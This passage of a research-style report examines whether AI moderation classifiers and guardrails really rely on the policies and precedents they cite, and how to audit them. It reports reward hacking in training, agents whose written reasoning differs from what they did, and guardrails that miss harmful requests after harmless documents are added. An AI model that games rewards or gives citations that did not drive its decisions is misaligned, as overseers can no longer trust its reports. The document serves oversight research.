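| Stored labels, with an instruction to work out each past decision again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Labels from a model that decided the cases again (four versions) | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
| Facts without labels | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| No precedents | 7.8 | 18.6 |

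By this measure, deciding the cases again removed most of the shift. DeepSeek saw no stored labels in the conditions in the last two rows, so those shifts come from removing labels or precedents, or from chance. A small figure elsewhere in the table therefore doesn't necessarily reflect wrong labels. A majority vote over four runs with the stored labels didn't help, because the wrong labels pushed every run in the same direction.

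Deciding the cases again also has a drawback when the library is clean. The decisions differed from the original method's in 21.6% to 30.4% of cases, compared with 14.7% when DeepSeek received the same prompt again. The increase over 14.7% was statistically reliable for only one of the four versions. DeepSeek had confirmed many of the library's correct labels beforehand, which may have given it an advantage as a checker.

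Hiding the labels takes fewer resources and worked about as well against random errors, but the facts of the precedents can still affect the decision. Precedents can be useful even in an imperfect library. With a quarter of the stored labels wrong, accuracy on 44 cases with clear answers was 94.7%, compared with 89.4% when the precedents were removed.

People can also check the labels before any search uses them. In *Case as Judge* (2026), twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases for CaseLaw, the system in which precedents vote. Other moderators relabelled a random tenth of the cases without seeing the original labels, and the team accepted a batch only if agreement exceeded 95%. Moderators later audited samples of new cases under the current policy. A platform that can't check every case should start with those the search returns most often, because errors in such cases did the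 most damage in the refund experiment.

### Reversing every label in Class-RAG's library

The best direct evidence on how precedents affect a safety classifier comes from Chen and colleagues, who reversed every label in Class-RAG's library and deleted the explanations. Class-RAG then labelled as unsafe 8,142 of the 8,181 harmless prompts it had previously labelled safe. Only 1,115 (about 12%) of the 9,076 unsafe prompts changed to safe. The exact figures are uncertain because the published counts add up to 17,260 prompts, but the paper gives the test set size as 16,344.

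After the reversal, the input still contained two examples with each label, but the examples closest to a harmless prompt were now usually labeled "unsafe". The classifier's changed answers suggest that it compares the prompt with the examples.

For most unsafe prompts, the label stayed "unsafe" even when every example was reversed. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the safety training of the underlying Llama model. A citation such as "Unsafe Example 1" is therefore weak evidence that the example was necessary for the label. The example may still have raised the model's confidence, but the published counts don't measure that.

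The difference matters when a platform wants to permit something it used to block. The platform may be able to block a new kind of abuse by adding unsafe examples, but still get false alarms on news quotations after adding safe ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Class-RAG struggles to follow safe examples. Reversing the whole library is an extreme test, though, and deleting the explanations at the same time makes it harder to isolate the effect of the labels.

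### Examples that contradict the written definition

After a policy change, the labels of old precedents can conflict with the written rule. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts in the classification of political texts, including news reports of protests, by attaching each written definition to a different label. When given no examples, the small model Mistral-7B followed the reassigned definitions in only 3% to 13% of cases on average, depending on the dataset.

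They also kept the retrieved texts fixed and swapped their labels, for example between "protest" and "rally". The model's answers moved toward the swapped labels, and including the written definitions reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. The model followed the new definitions much more often when the example labels matched them.

On the two tasks where retrieval helped substantially, a simple vote among the retrieved examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement, so much of the useful information was in the examples' labels. After a policy change, a platform should exclude the affected precedents from the search until somebody has relabelled them.

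### Harmless documents in the content under review

Retrieved documents can also reach a classifier as part of the content it has to label. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to pick a lock, and the chatbot retrieves encyclopedia articles about locks. A guardrail that screens the chatbot's input receives the articles together with the question. Harmless articles should not change the label because, unlike rules or precedents from the source library, they were not supplied to inform it.

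*RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested harmless documents of this kind. The researchers added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions. Three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, judged each question with and without the passages.

On average, the five models changed 10.9% of their judgements, with individual rates ranging from 3% to 24%. Llama Guard 4, the newest Llama Guard model, had the highest rate. The share of harmful questions that the models missed rose by about seven percentage points on average.

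For outputs, the models judged 54,179 chatbot answers. Each answer stayed the same, but the question before it appeared with or without the passages. Adding the passages changed 8.4% of the judgements on average, with a range of 5% to 15%. The researchers read 200 answers whose judgements had changed, and in 63.5% of them a correct judgement had become wrong.

They then varied the set-up to find out what mattered:

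- **Number of passages.** One passage was enough to change many judgements, and adding more had little further effect. For gpt-oss-20b judging outputs, the rate rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight.
- **Relevance.** Random passages changed fewer output judgements than relevant ones for four of the five models. For inputs, random passages reduced the changes in three models and increased them in two.
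- **Search method.** A search based on embeddings generally caused fewer changes than the original keyword search, but many remained.
- **Safety of the question.** On 1,569 harmless questions, about 14% of input judgements changed. Here most of the changes corrected false alarms, whereas on harmful questions most of them introduced errors.
- **Source of the answer.** The rate varied with the chatbot that had written the answer, and the same chatbot could cause few changes in one guardrail and many in another.

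The results for harmful and harmless questions suggest that ordinary encyclopedia text makes guardrails more likely to give the label "safe". This reduces false alarms but also makes the guardrails miss some harmful requests. The passages may not be the only cause, because the template that added them also included an instruction for the chatbot to answer from its own knowledge and the documents. A control with that instruction but no documents would help separate the effect of the instruction from that of the passages.

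Neither remedy that She and colleagues tried stopped retrieved documents from changing the guardrails' judgements. Making gpt-oss-120b reason longer reduced the rate of changed judgements by about 0.5 percentage points for inputs and 1.5 for outputs. With longer reasoning, gpt-oss-20b failed to reach a judgement in around 20% of cases. Telling the models to ignore retrieved documents reduced changes for three of the five input guardrails and all five output guardrails. But for four of the input guardrails, a larger share of the remaining changes turned a correct judgement into a wrong one.

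Two later papers, *LongGuard* (2026) and *RST-Guarder*, by Zhang and Wan, propose ways to improve guardrails on long inputs more generally, without further training. Length is unlikely to explain most of the changes that She and colleagues found, since one passage had nearly as much effect as ten.

A guardrail should consider some of the documents that come with the content. If a chatbot retrieves bomb-making instructions and repeats them, the retrieved document helps to show what the answer contains. The prompt should therefore mark the text under review, its background documents and the policy sources separately. The engineer can then test whether harmless background documents change the label, and whether editing the policy sources changes it when it should.

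### Four edits to the precedents

To test precedents in a safety classifier, an engineer can keep the post and the written rules fixed and make one edit at a time:

| Edit | What a change in the label suggests |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the precedents. | Their order affects the label. |
| Reverse their labels but keep their facts. | The recorded labels affect the new label. |
| Replace their facts but keep their labels. | The comparison with past facts affects the label. |
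| Remove all the precedents. | Their presence affects the label. |

Shuffling should never change the label. Reversing the precedents' labels shouldn't change it either if the written rules settle the case, but some change may be reasonable if the rules leave room for discretion. After replacing the facts, the engineer should also run the test with no labels shown, because a mismatch between facts and labels can itself confuse the classifier.

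As in a rule-change test, the result of every edit needs to be compared with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, because the label can change between runs without any edit. If a classifier answers "unsafe" with probability *p*, two independent runs give different labels with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.5, half of the pairs differ on average.

Counting changed labels can hide a strong effect. Suppose reversing the precedents' labels raises the probability of "unsafe" from 0.5 to 0.9. An original run and an edited run then give different labels with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, which is the same as for two original runs. The engineer should therefore run each version several times and compare how often each produces "unsafe".

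She should also check whether the shift makes the labels more accurate. Mazzoni and Failla found that precedents often changed how many posts the model Laya flagged without making it better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. She can detect this only if the test set includes posts whose correct labels people have already agreed on.

Finally, the engineer should save the citation from every run. If reversing the precedents' labels regularly changes the new label, but the classifier cites only rule 4.2 each time, the citation omits precedents that influenced the decision.

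## Building classifiers whose citations reflect the decision

Suppose a classifier cites rule 4.2 for almost every threat, but replacing the rule rarely changes its labels. An engineer can train it on written reasons that lead to the right label or on policies that change, or reward it for reasoning from its sources. She can also rebuild it so that the step that chooses the label receives little input except the rule. Some teams tested these remedies by changing the rules or the facts and checking the labels, while others only used a language model to judge the explanations.

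### Training on reasons

A classifier may write that a post contains a forbidden threat and then label it safe, or describe a post as harmless and then label it unsafe. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, call the first error under-enforcement and the second over-enforcement, and train guardrail models to make fewer of both.

They want the policy to govern the model's written reasoning about the content, and the reasoning to govern the label. They call this policy execution consistency. A language model scores two parts of it on a scale that ends at 10. Policy grounding, *S*<sub>pg</sub>, measures how well the reasoning applies the policy to the content. Decision entailment, *S*<sub>de</sub>, measures how well the label follows from the reasoning. The overall score is

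*S*<sub>pec</sub> = λ*S*<sub>pg</sub> + (1 − λ)*S*<sub>de</sub>

where λ sets the weight of each part. With equal weights, reasoning that applies rule 4.2 well (9) but ends in the wrong label (1) would score 5.

Training has two stages:

1. **Distillation.** A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the policy, the content and the correct label, and writes reasoning that leads to that label. The team discards examples with low consistency scores. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters, then learns to write the remaining reasoning and labels.
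2. **Alignment of internal components.** The team looks for attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens, that strongly affect the reasoning or the label. It adds up the average activations of each group, which gives one list of numbers for reasoning and one for labelling. Further training penalises the model when either list, or the difference between them, departs from reference lists computed on highly consistent examples.

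The table shows the results for the larger model, averaged over five test sets of user prompts and five of chatbot responses.

| Version | F1, prompts | Consistency, prompts | F1, responses | Consistency, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.9 | 8.02 | 68.1 | 8.42 |
| Without distillation | 75.9 | 9.13 | 77.9 | 9.30 |
| Without alignment | 81.1 | 9.11 | 80.8 | 9.09 |
| Both stages | 81.6 | 9.39 | 81.7 | 9.41 |

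GuardReasoner-8B, the best competing model, had an F1 of 80.8 on prompts and 81.2 on responses, so ConsisGuard leads by less than one point. Most of ConsisGuard's accuracy comes from distillation. Alignment added about 0.3 points of consistency, but the untrained model's consistency on prompts is 8.02 in one of the paper's comparisons and 8.39 in another, so the gain is hard to distinguish from variation in the scoring.

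The team also used the consistency score to choose the training examples, so a rise in the score was to be expected. An alternative training method, which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers, reached a higher consistency on prompts (9.65, against 9.36 for ConsisGuard in that comparison) but a lower F1 (80.7 against 81.6). Explanations can evidently get higher scores from the judge without the labels being more accurate.

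The alignment stage comes closest to addressing influence, because it acts on the model's internals. But the reference lists are averages over many examples, so a model could match the usual patterns for reasoning and for labelling even if its reasoning about a particular post had no effect on that post's label. To test for this, an engineer would have to edit the reasoning and check whether the label changes to match.

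Wang and colleagues tested consistency only by judging the text, not by changing the policy to see whether the labels changed with it. They describe the policy as one of the finished model's inputs, but the prompt they print for using the model has no place for one. Their model may have the same problem as LPG, which learned from similar reasoning and usually named the right clause, but barely changed its verdicts when that clause was rewritten.

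### Training on changed policies

The team behind *SingGuard*, a family of guardrail models from the Chinese company Ant Group, tries to prevent shortcuts from words to labels by showing the model the same content under different policies:

1. The team shows an item with the full policy, with a few of its rules, with a single relevant or irrelevant rule, or with several rules merged and reworded.
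2. It edits some rules, and has a language model write new ones that the default policy doesn't contain, such as a ban on particular kinds of financial advice.
3. It works out the correct label again under the policy shown.
4. Other models check that the rule is general and applies to the content. The team discards or revises examples that fail.

The newspaper's post could then appear twice, as "unsafe" under a policy with only rule 4.2 and as "safe" under one that adds rule 4.3. Both examples contain the word "burn", so the word no longer predicts the label.

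A second training stage uses reinforcement learning. In slow mode, the model writes a provisional label, checks the rules one by one, and then gives a final answer that names the violated rule. The team worried that the reasoning would merely rationalise the provisional label, so they reward the final answer and leave the provisional label out of the update. This lets the model learn to use its reasoning to correct that label. The reward is 0.8 for the right label and 0.2 for the right rule, so a correct label with the wrong citation still receives most of the reward.

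The team tested the models by changing the rules. The test set has equal numbers of four kinds of item, and the table shows how often each model gave the correct label. Qwen3-VL-8B is a general-purpose model without the guardrail training.

| Change of policy | Correct label | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, fast | SingGuard, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new rule forbids content that was already unsafe, and the old rule is gone | Unsafe | 52.4% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
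| Irrelevant rules join the policy | Safe | 94.4% | 89.2% | 91.6% |
| The rule that forbade the content is gone | Safe | 73.8% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| A new rule forbids content that was safe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 54.2% | 57.0% |
| Average | | 64.7% | 72.0% | 74.2% |

SingGuard is much better than Qwen3-VL-8B at applying new rules but no better at ignoring deleted ones. Slow SingGuard correctly labeled 66.4% of unsafe content, compared with 45.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B, while its false alarm rate on safe content was only slightly higher (18.1% compared with 15.9%), so a greater readiness to flag content doesn't fully explain the difference.

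Slow SingGuard still missed 43% of the items that a new rule had made unsafe. It also flagged 28% of the items whose rule had been removed, and no rule it cited for those items could have supported the label.

SingGuard follows some rules that are new to its default policy. But language models wrote the test rules in much the same way as the training rules, and a platform's own policy may look quite different. The scores also count each item separately, so they don't show how often the model was right about the same post both before and after a rule change.

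It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from training on changed policies. The main comparisons don't include a version of SingGuard trained only on fixed policies, and Qwen3-32B-Thinking, a larger general-purpose model that reasons before answering, averaged 70.9%.

The training doesn't seem to have harmed ordinary moderation. With fixed policies, the 8-billion-parameter SingGuard had an average F1 of 87.4 on text prompts, the highest of the models compared.

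The slow mode, which reasons carefully, takes 7.28 seconds per item, compared with 0.43 for the fast mode. In a hybrid mode, the model stops after the provisional label if it is confident enough and otherwise reasons in writing. The hybrid mode averaged 73.8% on the changed policies and took 0.67 seconds per item, so it probably reasoned in writing about fewer than one item in ten in the timing test.

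When the hybrid mode stops early, it returns a label without a rule. The fast mode names a rule, but only after the label. A platform that must give a reason for each removal could use the hybrid mode for screening and then run the slow mode on the content it flags.

### Rewarding faithful steps

Khan and Bhuyan found little sign that rewarding search agents for correct answers changes how they cite. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, also reward the steps in between. Their agents answer factual questions, so the evidence doesn't come from safety labels. An agent reasons in writing, sends a search query, reads the results, and repeats this until it answers. The team defines three kinds of faithfulness:

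- **Think-search.** The query follows from something that the reasoning identified as missing.
- **Information-think.** The reasoning after a search makes proper use of the results.
- **Think-answer.** The last piece of reasoning supports the answer.

Existing agents already did well on the first, so the team rewards only the other two:

*R* = *R*<sub>correct</sub> + 0.05*R*<sub>information-think</sub> + 0.02*R*<sub>think-answer</sub>

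*R*<sub>correct</sub> is 1 if the answer matches the reference. A 14-billion-parameter language model, trained to imitate the judgements of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assigns the information-think reward. It agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples. The think-answer reward checks only whether the words of the answer appear in the last piece of reasoning. Correctness has the most weight, since perfect steps add at most 0.07.

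The table shows averages over seven sets of questions. The "format" row is an existing agent that also received a reward for formatting its output correctly.

| What the training rewarded | Correct answers | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Correct answers and format | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| Correct answers and information-think | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
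| Correct answers and both kinds of faithfulness | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

The accuracy gain is small but seems stable, because three repeated training runs with the information-think reward reached between 44.2% and 44.6%. The gain in information-think faithfulness is larger, but the same small judge produced both the rewards and these scores. The reward model runs only during training, so it adds no step to the finished agent.

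The format row shows that an agent's written reasoning can differ greatly from what the agent does. That agent often went straight from one search to the next without discussing the results, and its faithfulness scores fell sharply. Its answers were as accurate as before, so it may well have used the documents without writing about them.

Conversely, an agent can earn both faithfulness rewards without relying on the document it cites, because the rewards depend only on the text. An agent that already knows the capital of Germany can learn to write "the second document states that Berlin is the capital" before answering "Berlin", even if it would have given the same answer without the document. Likewise, a classifier that reacts to the word "burn" could learn to write a flawless paragraph about rule 4.2.

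Zhou and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in one of their experiments. They normally train on correct answers first and introduce the faithfulness rewards gradually. When they used the information-think reward from the start, faithfulness on that measure rose to 76.6%, but 43.3% of answers were correct, compared with 44.7% under the gradual schedule. They call this reward hacking, which means learning to score well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to capture.

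They may be right, but the accuracy figures aren't enough to show it. The 43.3% is close to the agent's accuracy without a faithfulness reward, and an agent that relied more on its documents would make more mistakes when the documents were poor. The team could have separated the two explanations by changing the documents and checking whether the answers changed, but they judged only the text.

A training reward can include a rule-change test. The trainer would run the classifier on each example under two versions of the policy, one with a rule changed, and give the reward only if both labels are right. This takes at least two runs per example. It also rewards dependence on the policy as a whole, so the trainer would still have to check that the classifier cited the rule that changed. SingGuard's training is similar, but it rewards the label under each version separately.

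### Deciding from the rule and the extracted facts

An engineer can also limit what the deciding step is able to see:

1. An extraction step reads the post and answers factual questions about it. Does it contain a threat of violence? Is the threat a quotation in a news report?
2. A decision step receives the cited rule, its exceptions and the answers, but not the post.
3. The decision step returns the label.

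Let *e*(*x*) be the facts extracted from post *x*, and *r* the cited rule with its exceptions. The label is *g*(*r*, *e*(*x*)), where *g* is the decision step. The word "burn" can affect the label only by changing one of the extracted facts, and no uncited rule can affect it. If *g* is a language model, it can still ignore *r* and output "unsafe" whenever the facts include a threat, but a program that applies the rule as fixed logic can't. CaseLaw's vote among precedents is similar to this design because no language model acts after the search.

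*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed logic to check a chatbot's answers. For each fact, a language model assigns probabilities to "True" and "False", and the system divides the first by their sum. A logic program then computes the probability that each rule applies.

Suppose the program's only rule is that a post is unsafe if it contains a threat and the threat is not a quotation in news reporting. For the newspaper's post, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.95 that there is a threat and 0.80 that it is such a quotation. If the program treats the two facts as independent, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.95 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.19. This is below PL-Guard's threshold of 0.5, so the post stays up. Deleting the news exemption raises the probability to 0.95 and changes the label. If the model's facts are accurate, such a system passes a rule-change test by construction.

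Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. Another language model judged the chatbot's final answers.

| Method | Harmful answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12.3 |
| Policy in the chatbot's prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% | 14.8 |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% | 33.4 |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30.4 |

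PL-Guard let through one harmful answer and refused 36 safe prompts, while the judge let through 12 harmful answers and refused 13 safe prompts. Both took about the same time. The chatbot writes the final answer itself after receiving the program's recommendation, so the comparison isn't purely between ways of deciding.

The team also compared four versions of the policy. Expanding it from 4 facts to 16 reduced harmful answers from 4 to 1 and refusals from 41 to 36, but expanding it to 24 brought no further improvement. The versions differ in detail but forbid the same things, so the comparison didn't test the effect of changing a rule.

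### Leaked verdicts and missed facts

The facts in PL-Guard include whether the request is harmful and whether the response is harmful, which are close to being verdicts. A model can answer "Is this request harmful?" using what it learned about safety in training, and the logic program then passes that answer along. A rule appears to have decided the case when the model's answer had already determined the result. If the platform starts to permit lines quoted from films, the model may still label them harmful.

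A better question is "Does the writer say that he will damage someone's home?" The answer doesn't depend on what the policy permits. Engineers can check each question for leaks by asking whether someone who had never seen the policy could answer it. They should also restrict the answers to fixed choices or exact quotations, since a free description such as "a vile threat that breaks the rules" would carry the verdict into the decision step.

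*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) automates the writing of such questions. Strong language models turn a policy into narrow questions, cheaper models answer them without access to the full policy, and ordinary code combines the answers into a label. The system records the questions, the text they were asked about, and the answers for each decision, so an auditor can trace how it produced the label.

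The questions can still diverge from the clauses they stand for. Mazza and Levi therefore have other models invent content on which the program and the policy are likely to disagree. A strong model labels this content under the full policy, and the system rewrites the questions or the code where the program mislabeled it. The search starts with the whole policy as one question, and a broad question may remain if the cheap model answers it well, even if the question contains a verdict.

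The paper reports that its method had the best average accuracy of those compared, across four tasks including checking long records of what an AI agent did. Its labels also varied much less between runs than those of reasoning models. Most of the cost comes from the initial conversion, and the finished program runs on inexpensive models. The tests varied the content while the policy stayed the same.

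The finished program doesn't read the policy, so editing rule 4.2 has no effect until somebody converts the policy again. When the program cites rule 4.2, it is citing a converted version of the rule, and an auditor has to check that this version is accurate and current.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a similar system for reviewing confidentiality agreements against a company's policy. Models answer small factual questions from retrieved passages of the contract, and fixed logic decides whether the contract complies. Before use, the team tests each rule on a contract altered to violate it. If the rule misses the violation, a language model repairs the logic or the question. The test changes the facts but not the rule, so it can find a question that misses violations but not one that would be unaffected by a change of policy.

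Missed facts do the most damage in these designs. If the extraction step misses that the newspaper is quoting someone, the decision step will apply rule 4.2 correctly to the wrong facts, so the rule will influence the label without supporting it. A decision step that could read the post might have detected the quotation marks. A restricted decision step also can't correct the error if the search returns rule 4.2 without rule 4.3.

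Yes-or-no questions also hide uncertainty. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu and colleagues call a moderation case underdetermined if missing context could change the outcome. A screenshot of a threat with no source is such a case, because it doesn't show who made the threat or why someone posted it. The extraction step should be able to answer "unknown", and the system should send the post to a human reviewer when the label depends on that answer.

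Fixed logic can also be wrong about the policy. The controller in *Policy-as-Skill* spoiled about three decisions for every four that it corrected.

TrustJev, the system for authorisation decisions, provides the clearest test of restricting access to outside evidence. Its team changed both the rules and the facts, and found that the system handled attempts to override the refund limit less well when its policy-scoring component could read outside evidence. An engineer working on moderation would have to repeat the test on posts whose facts are hard to establish.

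## Auditing a classifier that cites its policy

At least three kinds of people use a classifier's citations. A moderator checking a removal wants to know whether the cited rule justifies it. The person who wrote the post wants to know which rule to dispute. An overseer, such as a regulator or the platform's audit team, reviews thousands of decisions to see which rules lead to the most removals.

For many purposes, the moderator and the writer of the post only need to know whether the cited rule supports the label. The overseer also needs to know whether the rule influenced the label, because narrowing rule 4.2 will hardly reduce removals if the classifier was reacting to certain words.

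### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms in the EU. In the text that the Council of the EU published, Article 17 obliges hosting services to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for certain restrictions. These include removing or demoting content and suspending payments or accounts, when the ground is that the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must contain at least:

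- the restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration;
- the facts and circumstances relied on, including, where relevant, whether the decision followed a report;
- where applicable, the use of automated means in taking the decision, including whether they detected the content;
- the legal or contractual ground relied on, with an explanation of why the content falls under it;
- the ways to seek redress, such as an internal complaint, an out-of-court settlement body or a court.

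The information must also be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, so that the user can use the available redress effectively. An output such as "unsafe, policy 4.2" does not meet this standard because it gives a ground without explaining why it applies to the post.

The list doesn't require the platform to show what caused the model's output. The Article refers to grounds "relied on", so a lawyer could argue that a rule the classifier found only after choosing its label doesn't qualify. But the Article sets no test for reliance, and a platform can disclose that it used automated means without knowing whether rule 4.2 influenced them.

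*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) explains that American courts judge a government agency's action on the grounds it gave at the time and distrust later "post hoc rationalization". This rule is mainly about timing, so a classifier that writes its citation a second after its label gives its reasons in time, even if the cited policy had no effect on the label.

The DSA also requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints, and platforms can't leave these decisions to automation alone. Providers above a certain size must publish yearly reports with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. An error rate counts wrong labels, so it misses cases where the label is correct but the cited source didn't influence it.

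### What the published statements contain

Online platforms also send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, cite an estimate that over 99.8% of these statements rely on the platform's own terms instead of a law. They point out that the law has no benchmark for "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", which leaves platforms to decide how much detail to give.

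Brandes examined 25 statements from the database, each from a different platform. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. On a stricter reading, only one statement explained it. In that case, the platform had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions it didn't use. Another statement had the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. The sample is small, 23 statements came from a single day, and users may have received fuller versions than the public ones.

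An overseer who looks for patterns in this database faces further problems. According to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), platforms record automation in two fixed fields, one for detecting content and one for deciding what to do with it. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no fully automated actions in the database.

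A tidy record can also be false. Brandes rewrote a truthful sample record to present a disputed decision as unanimous, and the altered version passed all four of the study's automatic checks. An auditor who wants to measure influence therefore needs to rerun the classifier or watch the platform do so.

### Citations raise trust, but few people check them

The experiments on how people respond to citations used chatbots and search engines, not moderation decisions. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) gave 4,927 American adults AI-written search answers and randomly varied whether the answers had reference links. The links increased trust in the answers and willingness to share them, just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. A general explanation of how the AI worked had no effect on average.

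In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

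Even the relevant citations in this experiment had no influence on the answers, because the team had ChatGPT answer first and then searched the web for matching pages. Participants therefore trusted answers more because of sources the model had not used, and they could not have discovered this from what they saw on the screen.

Participants checked citations in 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%) by hovering over them to see the web address. Those who checked gave lower ratings, but this may be because sceptical people check more often. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

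People seem to check even less in everyday use. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed the browsing of 900 American adults for a month in 2025. The participants clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary, though the study counted only the first three sources in each. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even with that instruction, the students hovered over at most about 22% of any system's references and clicked about 12%.

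*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested citations that open to show the steps behind a figure, such as which website visits the system had counted. In two experiments with 90 people each, participants rated correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate with these citations than with no explanation. The team was testing its own design, and the participants' task was to assess the claims. Still, the results suggest that a moderation notice should display the text of rule 4.2, its exceptions and the words in the post that broke the rule, instead of a rule number with a link.

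The effect of a source label may also be small and brief. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) found that indicators of sources or confidence slightly changed how people saw an answer. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Someone contesting a removal rarely learns whether the decision was correct, but has a stronger reason to read the cited rule than someone looking up a fact has to read its source.

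An overseer learns little from counting citations alone. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right in 85.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% and was right in 93.7%.

### A worked audit

Suppose an outside auditor examines the classifier that cites rule 4.2 (all figures here are invented). She first takes a random sample of 200 decisions from one month, all cases where the classifier labeled a post unsafe and cited a rule. Experts read each post, the classifier's explanation and the full policy, then judge whether the cited rule supports the label. They find that it does in 180 cases, or 90%.

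Another sample of 200 would have given a slightly different result. The Wilson interval is a common way to express this uncertainty. For a proportion *p* in a sample of *n*, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 180 out of 200, it runs from about 85% to 93%. A sample of 800 would make it roughly half as wide.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. Experts can also make mistakes, so two experts should judge each case separately, and the auditor should report how often they agreed. The interval also assumes that the cases are independent. If 50 of the 200 posts are copies of one abusive message, those 50 provide little more information than a single case would.

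Next, she tests whether the labels follow the policy. She chooses 100 posts that the classifier has correctly labelled unsafe and, for each one, changes a policy rule so that the correct label becomes "safe". The classifier changes its label to "safe" for 62 of the 100 posts, with an interval of about 52% to 71%.

As a control, she rewords each rule without changing its meaning. The label changes in 8 of the 100 cases. The difference is 54 percentage points, with a rough interval of 43 to 65.

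| Result | What she can claim | What she can't claim |
|---|---|---|
| 90% supported | The cited rule justified about nine in ten of that month's cited unsafe labels. | The cited rules influenced those labels, or the classifier catches nine in ten violations. |
| 62% followed the rule change | On these pairs, the classifier reached the new correct label about six times in ten. | The other 38% of the platform's citations are unfaithful. |
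| 8% changed under paraphrase | Rewording a rule can change the label even when its meaning stays the same. | The other 92% of the labels depend on the rule. |
| Difference of 54 points | Changing a rule's meaning affects the labels far more than rewording it. | The classifier applied the rule in exactly 54 cases. |

The 38 unchanged labels don't show whether the classifier ignored the original rule, misread the new rule, or understood the new rule but didn't apply it because it permits something the classifier was trained to treat as dangerous. A removal test would help distinguish these explanations.

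The 62 changed labels show that the classifier responded to the policy, but the auditor still has to check whether it had cited the rule she changed.

The 54-point difference is an average effect, not a count of posts. Some of the eight labels that changed under paraphrase may also have followed the rule, and the subtraction can't show which ones.

### Why the two percentages can't be multiplied

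The auditor can't multiply 90% by 62% and report that 56% of the citations are faithful, because the two figures come from different samples. The 90% comes from a random sample of real decisions, including wrong ones, while the 62% comes from posts she selected because their labels were right and she could write a suitable rule change. The classifier might follow its policy more or less often on ordinary posts.

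Even if both percentages described the same decisions, multiplying them would be wrong unless support and influence were unrelated. Suppose 90% of a set of citations were supported and 62% were influential. Multiplying gives 56%, but the share that were both could be anywhere from 52%, if all the unsupported citations were influential, to 62%, if every influential citation was supported.

To estimate the overlap, the auditor has to run both tests on the same decisions. For each of the 200 decisions in her random sample, she could replace the cited rule with one that permits the conduct, then have the classifier generate its reasons and label again. If 118 decisions have both a supporting citation and a label that changes to "safe", she can report an overlap of 59%, with an interval of about 52% to 66%.

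She still shouldn't call the other 41% unfaithful, because another rule may also forbid some of those posts. This test needs a paraphrase control too.

### Borderline posts and safe labels

A random sample contains few borderline posts, which are the ones people argue about most. If 10% of the cited unsafe labels concern borderline posts, a sample of 200 labels will include about 20 such posts. If experts find that the cited policy supports the label for 14 of those 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 85%, which is too wide to be useful.

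The auditor can instead draw 100 borderline posts and 100 ordinary ones. She needs to define "borderline" before the experts see anything, for example as having a probability of "unsafe" close to the threshold or containing a quotation. Suppose the experts find that the cited policy supports the label for 70 of the borderline posts and 92 of the ordinary ones. The interval for borderline posts is now 60% to 78%.

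The raw total, 162 out of 200, would give a misleading 81%, because borderline posts make up half of this sample but only a tenth of the decisions. Weighting each group by its real share gives

0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 92% = 89.8%

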